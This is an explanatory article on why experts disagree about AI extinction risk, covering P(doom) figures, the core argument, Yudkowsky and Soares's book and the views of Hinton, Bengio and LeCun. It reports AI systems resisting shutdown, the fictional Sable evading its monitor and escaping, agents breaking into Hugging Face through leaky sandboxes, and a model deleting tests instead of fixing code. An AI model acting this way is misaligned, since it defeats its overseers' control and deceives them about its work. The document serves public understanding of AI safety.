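# Expert and public opinion on AI extinction risk: worriers, sceptics and why they disagree

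## What the dispute is about and who takes part

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Experts disagree widely about the size of that risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computer science's highest prize) for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, puts the chance below 0.01%, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks catastrophe is nearly certain. His reported estimate is 99% in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 99.99% in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and 99.999999% in the TechRadar article. Even the lowest of these is about ten thousand times LeCun's upper limit.

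Most public estimates lie in between. Axios listed Elon Musk at around 20%, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, at 10 to 20%. In this dispute, worriers are people who think the risk is large enough to shape policy now. Sceptics think the risk is negligible, unfounded or too speculative to shape policy now. Opponents often call the worriers "doomers".

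Such a figure is called P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The measure is loose because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out, many speakers leave out the time span, and "doom" may mean extinction or permanent disempowerment. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in 2023 that there was about a 46% chance of humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of most people dying in that time. Either number could be reported as his P(doom), depending on the definition. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for a probability, Yampolskiy first asked for the time frame (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are probably best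 read as rough reports of how worried somebody is.

### The basic argument

Worriers word their case in many ways and lean on different parts of it, but it usually comes down to four premises:

1. AI will come to exceed human ability at nearly every mental task.
2. The goals of such a system may not be the goals its makers wanted it to have.
3. A system with the wrong goals would resist attempts to correct it or switch it off.
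4. It could win that contest.

If all four hold, humanity loses control of its future, which could end in extinction. Deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with AI's help, is a separate worry because it does not depend on the AI having goals of its own. Most of the dispute over extinction is about loss of control.

Modest disagreements about each premise compound into very large ones about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends at 41%. Someone who gives each 50% ends at about 6%, and 10% for each yields 0.01%, which is close to LeCun's estimate. Very high estimates are harder to reach this way, since even 95% for each premise yields only 81%.

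Yampolskiy reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He compares keeping a superintelligent system under control to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because the system keeps learning and changing and the safeguards must never fail. For example, if the chance of a fatal failure were 5% a year, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the yearly risk stays high. If people learn from small failures and the risk falls quickly enough, the total risk can stay low indefinitely. Yampolskiy replies that an existential failure would leave nobody to learn from it, but people might still learn from the smaller failures that came before.

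#### Will AI exceed human ability?

Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match humans across the full range of mental tasks, though definitions vary. Field's survey of AI experts, for instance, defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, which some people would call superintelligence.

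Sceptics who dispute this premise seldom claim that machines can never outdo people. They say that it is a long way off, or that it will not come from large language models (LLMs), the systems that learn to predict text and underlie today's chatbots and agents. LeCun has argued for years that LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence, and now runs a new company, AMI Labs, that is pursuing a different design. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, also doubts that machines will outdo people soon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but insists that AI is already doing harm.

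#### Would its goals be the wrong ones?

Misalignment is when an AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Grey and Segerie recount a small real case. While OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, a coding error turned a plus into a minus, so the training rewarded the text it should have discouraged. The model kept producing fluent English but made it as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished.

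The accident also illustrates orthogonality, the claim that a system can have any level of intelligence together with almost any goal. The model kept its skill while its target reversed. A sceptic can accept orthogonality, because it means only that bad goals are possible, and it also allows for a brilliant system with harmless goals. To show that bad goals are likely, worriers need further support, such as the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that training shapes an AI's behaviour without letting anyone choose its underlying goals.

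The investor Marc Andreessen rejects this premise. His 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Worriers reply that AI does not need to be alive to be dangerous. A chess program, for example, can take an opponent's queen without wanting anything in Andreessen's sense.

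#### Would it resist correction?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek survival, resources and freedom from interference. The standard example comes from Stuart Russell, co-author of the best-known AI textbook. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone has switched it off. A robot clever enough to work this out therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even though its goal is harmless and nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation.

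Russell thinks the problem is the robot's certainty about its goal. He and colleagues at Berkeley, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, made the point with a small mathematical model, the off-switch game. The robot has three options: act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let its owner decide whether to press the switch. Let U be the value of the action to the owner, which the robot does not know. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average over the robot's guesses. Switching off is worth zero. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because a sensible owner lets the action go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting at once or switching off. Suppose the robot thinks the coffee is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, and waiting is worth 5.

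However, a robot that is already sure U is positive gains nothing by waiting, and it does worse by waiting if its owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake. So a machine's reason to leave the switch alone depends on it staying unsure of what people want and trusting them to know better. Russell would like to build machines like this, but it is unclear whether anyone can train an LLM to be unsure in the right way.

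Many sceptics find all this too elaborate, since people can switch the AI off. LeCun takes a similar view of the rogue-AI incidents of 2026, which included a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames bad engineering and leaky "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said. A worrier could say the same, since Russell's robot also does exactly what its owner asked.

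#### Could it win?

When Fridman pressed him on how an AI might kill everyone, Yampolskiy declined to give a plan. He said that squirrels plotting to kill humans would never think of the methods humans could, and that people would likewise never think of the methods a superintelligence could. Fridman objected that the ways to commit mass murder are limited and that people can prepare for them. Yampolskiy granted that defenders could keep up for a while, but said they couldn't do so indefinitely because "attackers only need to find one exploit".

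The squirrel comparison shows that failing to imagine a method is weak evidence of safety, but it does not show that a method exists. Sceptics of this premise argue that power takes more than intelligence, because a plan also needs materials, factories, time for experiments and the cooperation of people or other AIs (which may side with humans), and thinking harder does not remove those limits.

People rarely reject just one premise. Field surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect drives for self-preservation and control to emerge by themselves. The sample was small, and only about a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, but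 the pattern is easy to recognise in the public debate. It suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how people picture AI, which determines their views on several premises at once.

### How capable, and how dangerous

People disagree about how capable AI will soon be and, separately, about how dangerous that would be. P(doom) obscures this by reducing both opinions to a single number.

Amodei, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio expect AI to become highly capable soon and think that will be very dangerous. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, expects less from current systems and little danger from their successors. Marcus is also unimpressed by current systems but sees plenty of danger in them, though well short of extinction.

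Another group expects AI to become very capable but pose little danger. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) calls them accelerationists and names Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on. Huang calls the extinction warnings nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Everyone in this group expects AI to transform the economy soon, and several have invested fortunes in it. Showing them a more impressive model doesn't change their view of the danger, because capability isn't their crux (the question whose answer would change their minds).

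A person can also doubt that highly capable AI is close and still be very worried. Russell came near this position in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that human-level AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict, but that the field should rebuild its foundations anyway. Yudkowsky's central claim does not depend on a date either. eNCA places most of the big companies in a cautious middle and describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as talking about AI's dangers while continuing to accelerate.

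### From Good's "last invention" to a call for prohibition

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing, set out the core of the first premise in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

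Much of the later literature is about that proviso. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), which made orthogonality and instrumental convergence standard terms. The book also popularised his best-known illustration, in which an AI given the job of making paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people.

The argument reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group under the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced systems. Thousands of people signed it, including Musk, but the pause did not happen. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global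 priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement's brevity helped, because signatories did not have to say how likely extinction was or what anyone should do about it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, demanded far more than the one-sentence statement of 2023. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the early signatories, along with religious leaders and politicians of left and right, and described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatories later passed 71,000. Altman and Amodei, who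 had both signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one at the launch. By September 2026, when a former Anthropic researcher's warning set off a public alarm, both sides had been making the same arguments for years.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has changed a great deal since the 2023 statements. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes half the time. On METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research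 are still improving fast and are becoming harder to measure. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI is also speeding up its own development. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Progress is slower where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sceptics who reject the first premise now have a much weaker case than in 2023, and it rests mostly on tasks like these, which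 require judgment.

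## Yudkowsky and Soares: the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest case for near-certain extinction. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organisation working on AI safety, and Soares is its president. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In it they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die. They say nobody today is close to knowing how to make a safe one, though they don't claim that making one is impossible.

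The book became a New York Times bestseller, and The New Yorker and The Guardian both named it one of the year's best. Reviewers disagreed sharply. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismissed it as a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to distrust Yudkowsky's confidence, though it doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong. Soares was still presenting the argument in public in 2026, and Aaronson (2026) announced a talk and public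 questioning at the University of Texas at Austin that February.

### How training could produce the wrong aims

The argument starts from how companies make LLMs. As Lawfare explains in its review, engineers arrange billions of numbers, and a training procedure then adjusts them bit by bit until the output scores well. Nobody writes down the rules by which a model answers, and Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". The engineers understand the procedure and can measure the model's behaviour, but they can't tell what the model is aiming at by looking at the numbers.

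Training therefore selects for behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour. A model that cares about its users and a model that only likes being praised by them might score equally well for years. They would behave differently once they had options that they never had in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that aims do diverge in this way is human evolution, a comparison Yudkowsky had made in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, but it didn't give people that goal. Nobody even had the concept before the 20th century. Instead people ended up with hunger, lust, a taste for sweet things and a liking for status, which tended to lead to surviving children in their ancestors' conditions. When people became powerful enough to satisfy these drives directly, they invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener that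 provides almost no energy. Even biologists who understand natural selection use contraception, so a superintelligence could likewise know exactly what its makers had wanted and still not care.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the comparison to AI through Mink, a fictional chatbot trained to keep users talking. The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worries about AI but puts his P(doom) below 25%, summarises their scenarios for a superintelligent Mink in *Book Review* (2025). In the simplest, it cages people and forces them to chat. If it prefers artificial partners, it kills the people and makes its own. It might also discover that strings of nonsense trigger its sense of a good conversation more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids work on people. Or it might come to prefer angry partners, for reasons as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many such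 complications at once, and conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

Odd preferences would be harmless in a passive system, but companies want AI that can finish long, difficult jobs, and training for success rewards systems that plan, persist and find ways round obstacles. Whatever such a system wants, instrumental convergence gives it reason to push people aside, even if it doesn't hate anyone. In the book's disaster story, people may die because waste heat from the AI's factories boils the oceans.

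### Why there would be only one try

Engineers usually learn by watching things fail. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working when it matters most. They divide the development of AI into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could do both and so must never want to. Testing is safe only Before, so engineers have to rely on those results still holding After.

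*A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* prompted a long discussion of this point, which reproduces Yudkowsky and Soares's own illustration. Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well. But the townspeople could still have beaten him up and taken the job away, so you learn little from the trial about what he will do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI in a laboratory that it was able to take over. But they would be relying on a theory of how its thinking changes as it grows more powerful, and they couldn't fully test that theory until the AI really could take over.

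Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed without a realistic trial, as with space probes that nobody can repair after launch. But those engineers could rely on well-tested physics, while AI researchers have no comparably well-tested theory of minds.

### From a serious risk to near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares are reluctant to state their own P(doom), which Alexander guesses is around 95 to 99%. Suppose that extinction requires five things once someone builds a superintelligence: it has aims nobody chose, those aims conflict with human survival, it acts on them, nobody stops it in time, and it wins. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of extinction is 0.9^5, or 59%. To reach 95% overall, each step must be about 99% likely, and to reach 99%, each must be about 99.8% likely. Alternatively, the total could be that high if there were many independent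 routes to disaster, since five routes with a 50% chance each would give 97%.

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly claim that the steps in their argument are close to certain. They think only a tiny share of the aims that training could produce would be best served by a world full of flourishing people, so a training process that can't select a particular aim will produce one of the others. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the one "easy call" in a future that is otherwise hard to predict. Yudkowsky reasoned the same way in his reply to the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib (2016). He compared AI development to building a bridge while arguing about who should get the pot of gold, with nobody asking how strong the steel has to be. If the bridge will collapse by default, many things have to go right for it to be safe.

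The one-try argument comes closer to describing many routes to extinction, so multiplying probabilities here lowers the chance of survival instead of the chance of doom. In the discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, a comment that appears to be Yudkowsky's supposes that two dozen things change between Before and After. Researchers notice twelve of them early, in weaker systems, and foresee another six. If humanity had an even chance of surviving each of the six surprises that remain, it would have a 1.6% chance of surviving them all. Even a 90% chance of handling each of the original twenty-four changes would give only an 8% chance of survival.

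This is probably the best argument for near-certainty, but it depends on the surprises being independent and fatal. The same researchers would use the same tools on the same system, so success with one problem would make success with the others more likely. Some of the changes might not matter at all, and if only one of the six could kill, the chance of survival would be 50%. Christiano points out that there can also be many routes to a good outcome. Five independent ways of making AI safe, with a 20% chance each, would give a 67% chance that at least one works. A second admiring review, also titled *Book Review*, accepts the book's thesis but would add "probably" before "dies".

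### Breeding, drift and inherited values

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) answers an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments, but most of it applies to the book. Christiano agrees with much of the list, including that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, that this could look like an abrupt coup, and that there may be no consensus about the danger before it arrives. He objects to how confident Yudkowsky is in his conclusions.

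He considers evolution a weak comparison because nobody directed it, whereas people can shape training on purpose, as breeders shape animals. If someone had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he expects they would be friendly and correctable across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones then took over the breeding, it might keep working far beyond current human abilities. His conclusion is tentative and doesn't show that training will work on a superintelligence, but it makes "vanishingly unlikely" look too strong.

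Actual models provide some evidence on this. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) remarks on how friendly LLMs have turned out to be and cites research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing made it worse in many unrelated ways. This suggests that models have something like a general direction for good and evil, in which case training a model to be good in some respects may make it good in others. But Alexander also notes that many current AIs cheat on their tasks, and that further training to achieve goals could have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect to see a friendly chatbot Before, so its good behaviour can't settle the matter.

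The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), arguing that the same reasoning would apply to human descendants. They too will change unpredictably, through culture and selection, and will be far more powerful than anyone who stays the same. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, Hanson says, we should expect them to be joyless and to kill whoever is weaker. A reply in the comments, evidently by Yudkowsky, compares values to an engine. It argues that random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine but knowledgeable changes need not, and that people who value fun can choose to make descendants who value it too. Hanson asked why such knowledgeable changes should be more feasible for human descendants than for AI.

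Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer is probably that human descendants start with human brains, which carry much of what people care about. Hanson suspects they do think this, and that they underrate how far culture can change what people want. The disagreement is then about how much of what people value comes from biology, which is an easier question to answer than whether all change is fatal. It also leaves open the possibility that LLMs could acquire some human values, since they start out by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

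### Could people learn from smaller failures?

Christiano says Yudkowsky's one-try argument conflates two claims: that people must get alignment (making an AI's aims match the intended ones) right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn much from experiments and failures before then. He accepts the first but rejects the second, because researchers can build and study small models of the expected failures. He also thinks an AI would find it hard to hide its abilities until its chance came, because training keeps rewarding impressive results and would select against any system that held back. So by the time an AI could design advanced nanotechnology, people would already have seen other AIs do something slightly less impressive.

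An alignment researcher makes a similar case in the discussion of *A non review*. The researcher argues that there will be many Bobs, each a little more capable than the last and each with a real job. One does the work of an intern, a later one manages a team, and an even later one is the mayor of a town. For the takeover to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher finds it easier to imagine humanity having many warnings and ignoring them all.

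Yudkowsky's answer seems to be a comparison, made in the discussion of *The Problem*, with someone raising a dragon in your city. However much experience they have with the harmless baby, the dragon will at some point be able to burn the city down, and what they learned from the baby must then hold for the adult. This is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or in ten years, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners. On learning from failures, commenters point out that an Anthropic model was already deleting software tests that it should have passed by fixing the code, and nobody paused development to solve that first.

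One critic replied that the adult dragon may differ from the baby in ways that don't matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The critic grants that the difference would matter a great deal if the AI was working against its makers, because it would hide the problem until it could win. The one-try argument therefore seems to depend mainly on whether AIs will begin to plot against people before people have good ways of catching them.

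Events in 2026 partly supported both sides. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a serious failure by AIs that were nowhere near able to take over the world. This was the kind of warning the gradualists expected. The companies then built more capable models, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

Christiano also hopes that AI will help solve the problem. He wrote that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI has reached that point or is close to it, though the help may be coming more slowly for work that requires judgment.

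Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI able to solve alignment would already be clever enough to be dangerous. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* quotes their view that human scientists have made only a little progress in seventy years at understanding how to craft intelligence. Alexander is more hopeful. He thinks an AI no smarter than the best human researchers might be able to solve the problem, since a company could run millions of copies of it for the equivalent of centuries of work. He admits that such an AI might only pretend to try.

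### A sudden takeover by one system

The book's disaster story is about an AI called Sable. Its makers use a new technique that makes it much cleverer the more chips it has, and they run it on all their chips at once to solve some hard mathematics. Sable begins to think about improving itself and escaping, in terms that the system monitoring it doesn't recognise. It passes its plans to the weaker version that the company releases to the public. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and set up a laboratory. They spread a mild virus that gives people cancer a month later, and humanity gives Sable vast computing power so that it can look for cures.

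Alexander thinks the new technique rigs the story by turning a world with many competing AIs, all improving over several years, into one where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous within hours. If Yudkowsky and Soares believe such a jump is likely, he says, this is the main source of their disagreement with everyone else, and they should have spent more time defending it. Christiano made much the same objection in 2022. He argued that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will be nearly as capable and will already have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research.

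Hanson has been arguing with Yudkowsky about this since 2008, when they debated online whether an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond all others. Hanson does expect rapid change. According to *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition in the next few centuries after which the world economy may double every few months, but he expects it to involve many firms and many AIs. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson describes the most likely future as lawful capitalism, in which companies test their AIs closely because they and their customers bear most of the harm from mistakes. The worst failures would then resemble a military coup, or managers stealing from a firm's owners, and wouldn't usually threaten everybody else.

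Hanson says that for one system to take over suddenly, it would have to find a way of improving itself that is much faster than any earlier method and works for nearly every task, and that method would have to stay secret within one project. The AI would also have to turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals would have to change radically, without its owners noticing. He puts the chance of all this well below 1%. Six conditions with a 40% chance each would give 0.4%, so his estimate could be right even if none of them is absurd, provided they are fairly independent. A worrier could reply that they tend to occur together, since an AI that improves itself quickly would also be good at keeping secrets.

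*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* rejects Hanson's reliance on past trends. It argues that to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb would wipe out humanity, you would study the bomb, not past rates of economic change. In the comments, someone who appears to be Hanson asks how else one could estimate such rates. Another commenter doubts that companies test as well as Hanson believes. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software that most of the internet relied on, went unnoticed for about two years, and a flaw called Log4Shell for about seven. These cases show that owners can miss a dangerous fault for years, but they are weaker evidence that owners would miss an AI becoming far more capable than its rivals, which would be much harder to overlook.

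Yudkowsky uses his dragons to argue that the danger remains even without a sudden takeover, but speed could still change the odds a lot. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a critic estimated that a three-year period with AIs of roughly human ability would cut the chance of a takeover to about a third. That would lower a starting estimate of 95% to about 32%, which is still a terrible risk. Even in the gradual future Hanson describes, AIs might come to own most of the wealth and humans might no longer run their civilisation. He thinks that outcome could be fair, but many worriers would count it as a catastrophe.

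### The case for a treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban because, if any superintelligence would kill everyone, even a careful company or country gains nothing by building it first. Under their proposal, the leading countries would sign a treaty to stop further AI progress. Anyone assembling a large number of AI chips would have to accept inspections, and people without a licence could own only a few chips, perhaps fewer than ten. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because these would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. Countries that broke the rules would face the usual arms control measures and, as a last resort, military strikes on their data centres, even if they threatened nuclear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the ban to last for decades and suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that cleverer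 people can work on the problem.

Alexander thinks this response is proportionate if one accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, and that governments could enforce it if they all wanted to. He is less sure how to make them want to. Yudkowsky and Soares ask leaders to signal that they would halt if others did, and ask everyone else to protest, vote and persuade the people they know. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and approached China.

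Yudkowsky and Soares also think that better company practices and more safety research are far too weak to substitute for a treaty. Alexander disagrees. He estimates that P(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with an excellent, well-funded alignment team that had years to work than with a mediocre team in a hurry. If he is right, these measures could reduce the risk substantially even without a treaty.

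But the case for a treaty doesn't depend on near-certainty. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed some other way, for example by a dictator with an obedient superintelligence or by a nuclear war on the way there. The combined chance of these outcomes is 44%, and he calls himself more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety.

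## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: three founders of deep learning who disagree

Some sceptics hold it against Yudkowsky and Soares that they have spent their careers outside the companies and university groups that build AI. That objection doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who with Yann LeCun developed deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from large amounts of data. LeCun worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in the late 1980s, and he and Bengio were later colleagues at Bell Labs. All three know how neural networks work, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain why they disagree about the danger. Hinton and Bengio now fear that AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*), and he hasn't softened his view since.

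### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risks. He had spent much of his career trying to understand the brain, and had assumed artificial networks would improve as they became more like it. In early 2023 he began to think digital networks already had an advantage no brain could match. People pass on what they learn mostly in words, and Hinton puts the content of a sentence at roughly a hundred bits. Identical copies of a digital network can each train on different material and then average the changes to their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. With a trillion weights, each exchange carries trillions of bits, and every copy gains what the others learned. He was also struck that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, held far more facts than any person, despite having perhaps a hundredth as many connections as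 a brain.

LeCun tells the story differently. The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed him before the Munk Debate, a public debate on AI held in Toronto in June 2023. He said that his old friend Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" on realising that human-level AI might be about 20 years away instead of 50 or 100, and had only then started to worry about consequences that others had long considered. Timing was certainly part of Hinton's change of mind, and his estimates have kept shrinking. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of his appearance on the BBC's Newsnight that September, he used to think a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thinks ten or less. But his point about copies doesn't depend on dates, because it is a reason to expect machines to overtake people at some stage and then continue to advance.

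Bengio told The Hub that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind within the previous few months. He was impressed that the advance had needed no new science, only more computing power and data. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous in itself. It answered immediately, by something like intuition, and lacked what he calls System 2, the ability to deliberate before answering. He said researchers might find what was missing in a few years or a few decades, and he would worry either way, because governments had taken decades to do "not much" about climate change.

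In September 2024, about fifteen months after that interview, OpenAI released the first widely used LLM trained to reason at length before answering. Whether this is all Bengio meant by System 2 is debatable, but something close to it arrived at the early end of his range.

### What their numbers mean

Hinton first gave a figure in 2023, when he said there was about a 10% chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity. A year later he raised it to between 10 and 20%, this time for extinction within thirty years. He also said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%, and that he quoted the lower range out of respect for the many people he knew who thought the danger was smaller.

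The time span of his estimates has also changed. When the presenter of Newsnight asked about a claim that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate this properly, but that to say 1% would be silly. A 10% chance over thirty years works out at about 0.35% a year, and a 10% chance over ten years at about 1%, so the same 10% can mean roughly three times the annual risk. A month later he returned to 10 to 20% over the coming decades, in a Guardian interview that 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) summarises.

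Jensen Huang of Nvidia had complained that this number has no basis in science or research, and that a scientist saying it doesn't make it scientific. Hinton more or less agreed. He told the Guardian that he wasn't making a prediction and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over. The comparison doesn't require a precise figure, but it assumes the risk is more than negligible, which Huang and LeCun deny. LeCun also blames the warnings for damaging teenagers' mental health, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). That may be a good reason to phrase them carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

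The probabilities attributed to Bengio are easy to misread without their definitions. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, originally reported that he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for superhuman AI arriving at all, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that his own estimate of a catastrophic outcome was around 20%, a figure that included people deliberately turning AI against humanity. He has since said that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable, so a much lower estimate would not change his policy views.

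LeCun's estimates are low but not very stable. He has put the risk at less than 0.01%, and he said at the Munk Debate that extinction by AI was about as likely as extinction by an asteroid. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was debating against him, put the asteroid risk at one in a hundred million, ten thousand times lower than LeCun's upper limit. LeCun's low figure also depends on his assumption that engineers will do their job. He told The Hub that if AI couldn't be made safe, people wouldn't build it. Hinton and Bengio are less willing to assume this, so much of their disagreement with LeCun is about how the people who build AI will behave.

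### What Hinton and Bengio propose

Hinton addressed a briefing for senators at the US Capitol in September 2026. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that, even without a malicious user, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Hinton said today's systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal someone gives them, and he would like their main concern to be human well-being. Since 2025 he has argued that people can't hope to dominate something much cleverer than they are, and that the best model is a mother and her baby, where the baby gets its way because the more intelligent mother cares about it. He hasn't explained how to train such an instinct into an AI. He also wants international regulation, and thinks governments will eventually cooperate because none of them wants AI to replace humanity, but he doubts whether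 they will do so in time.

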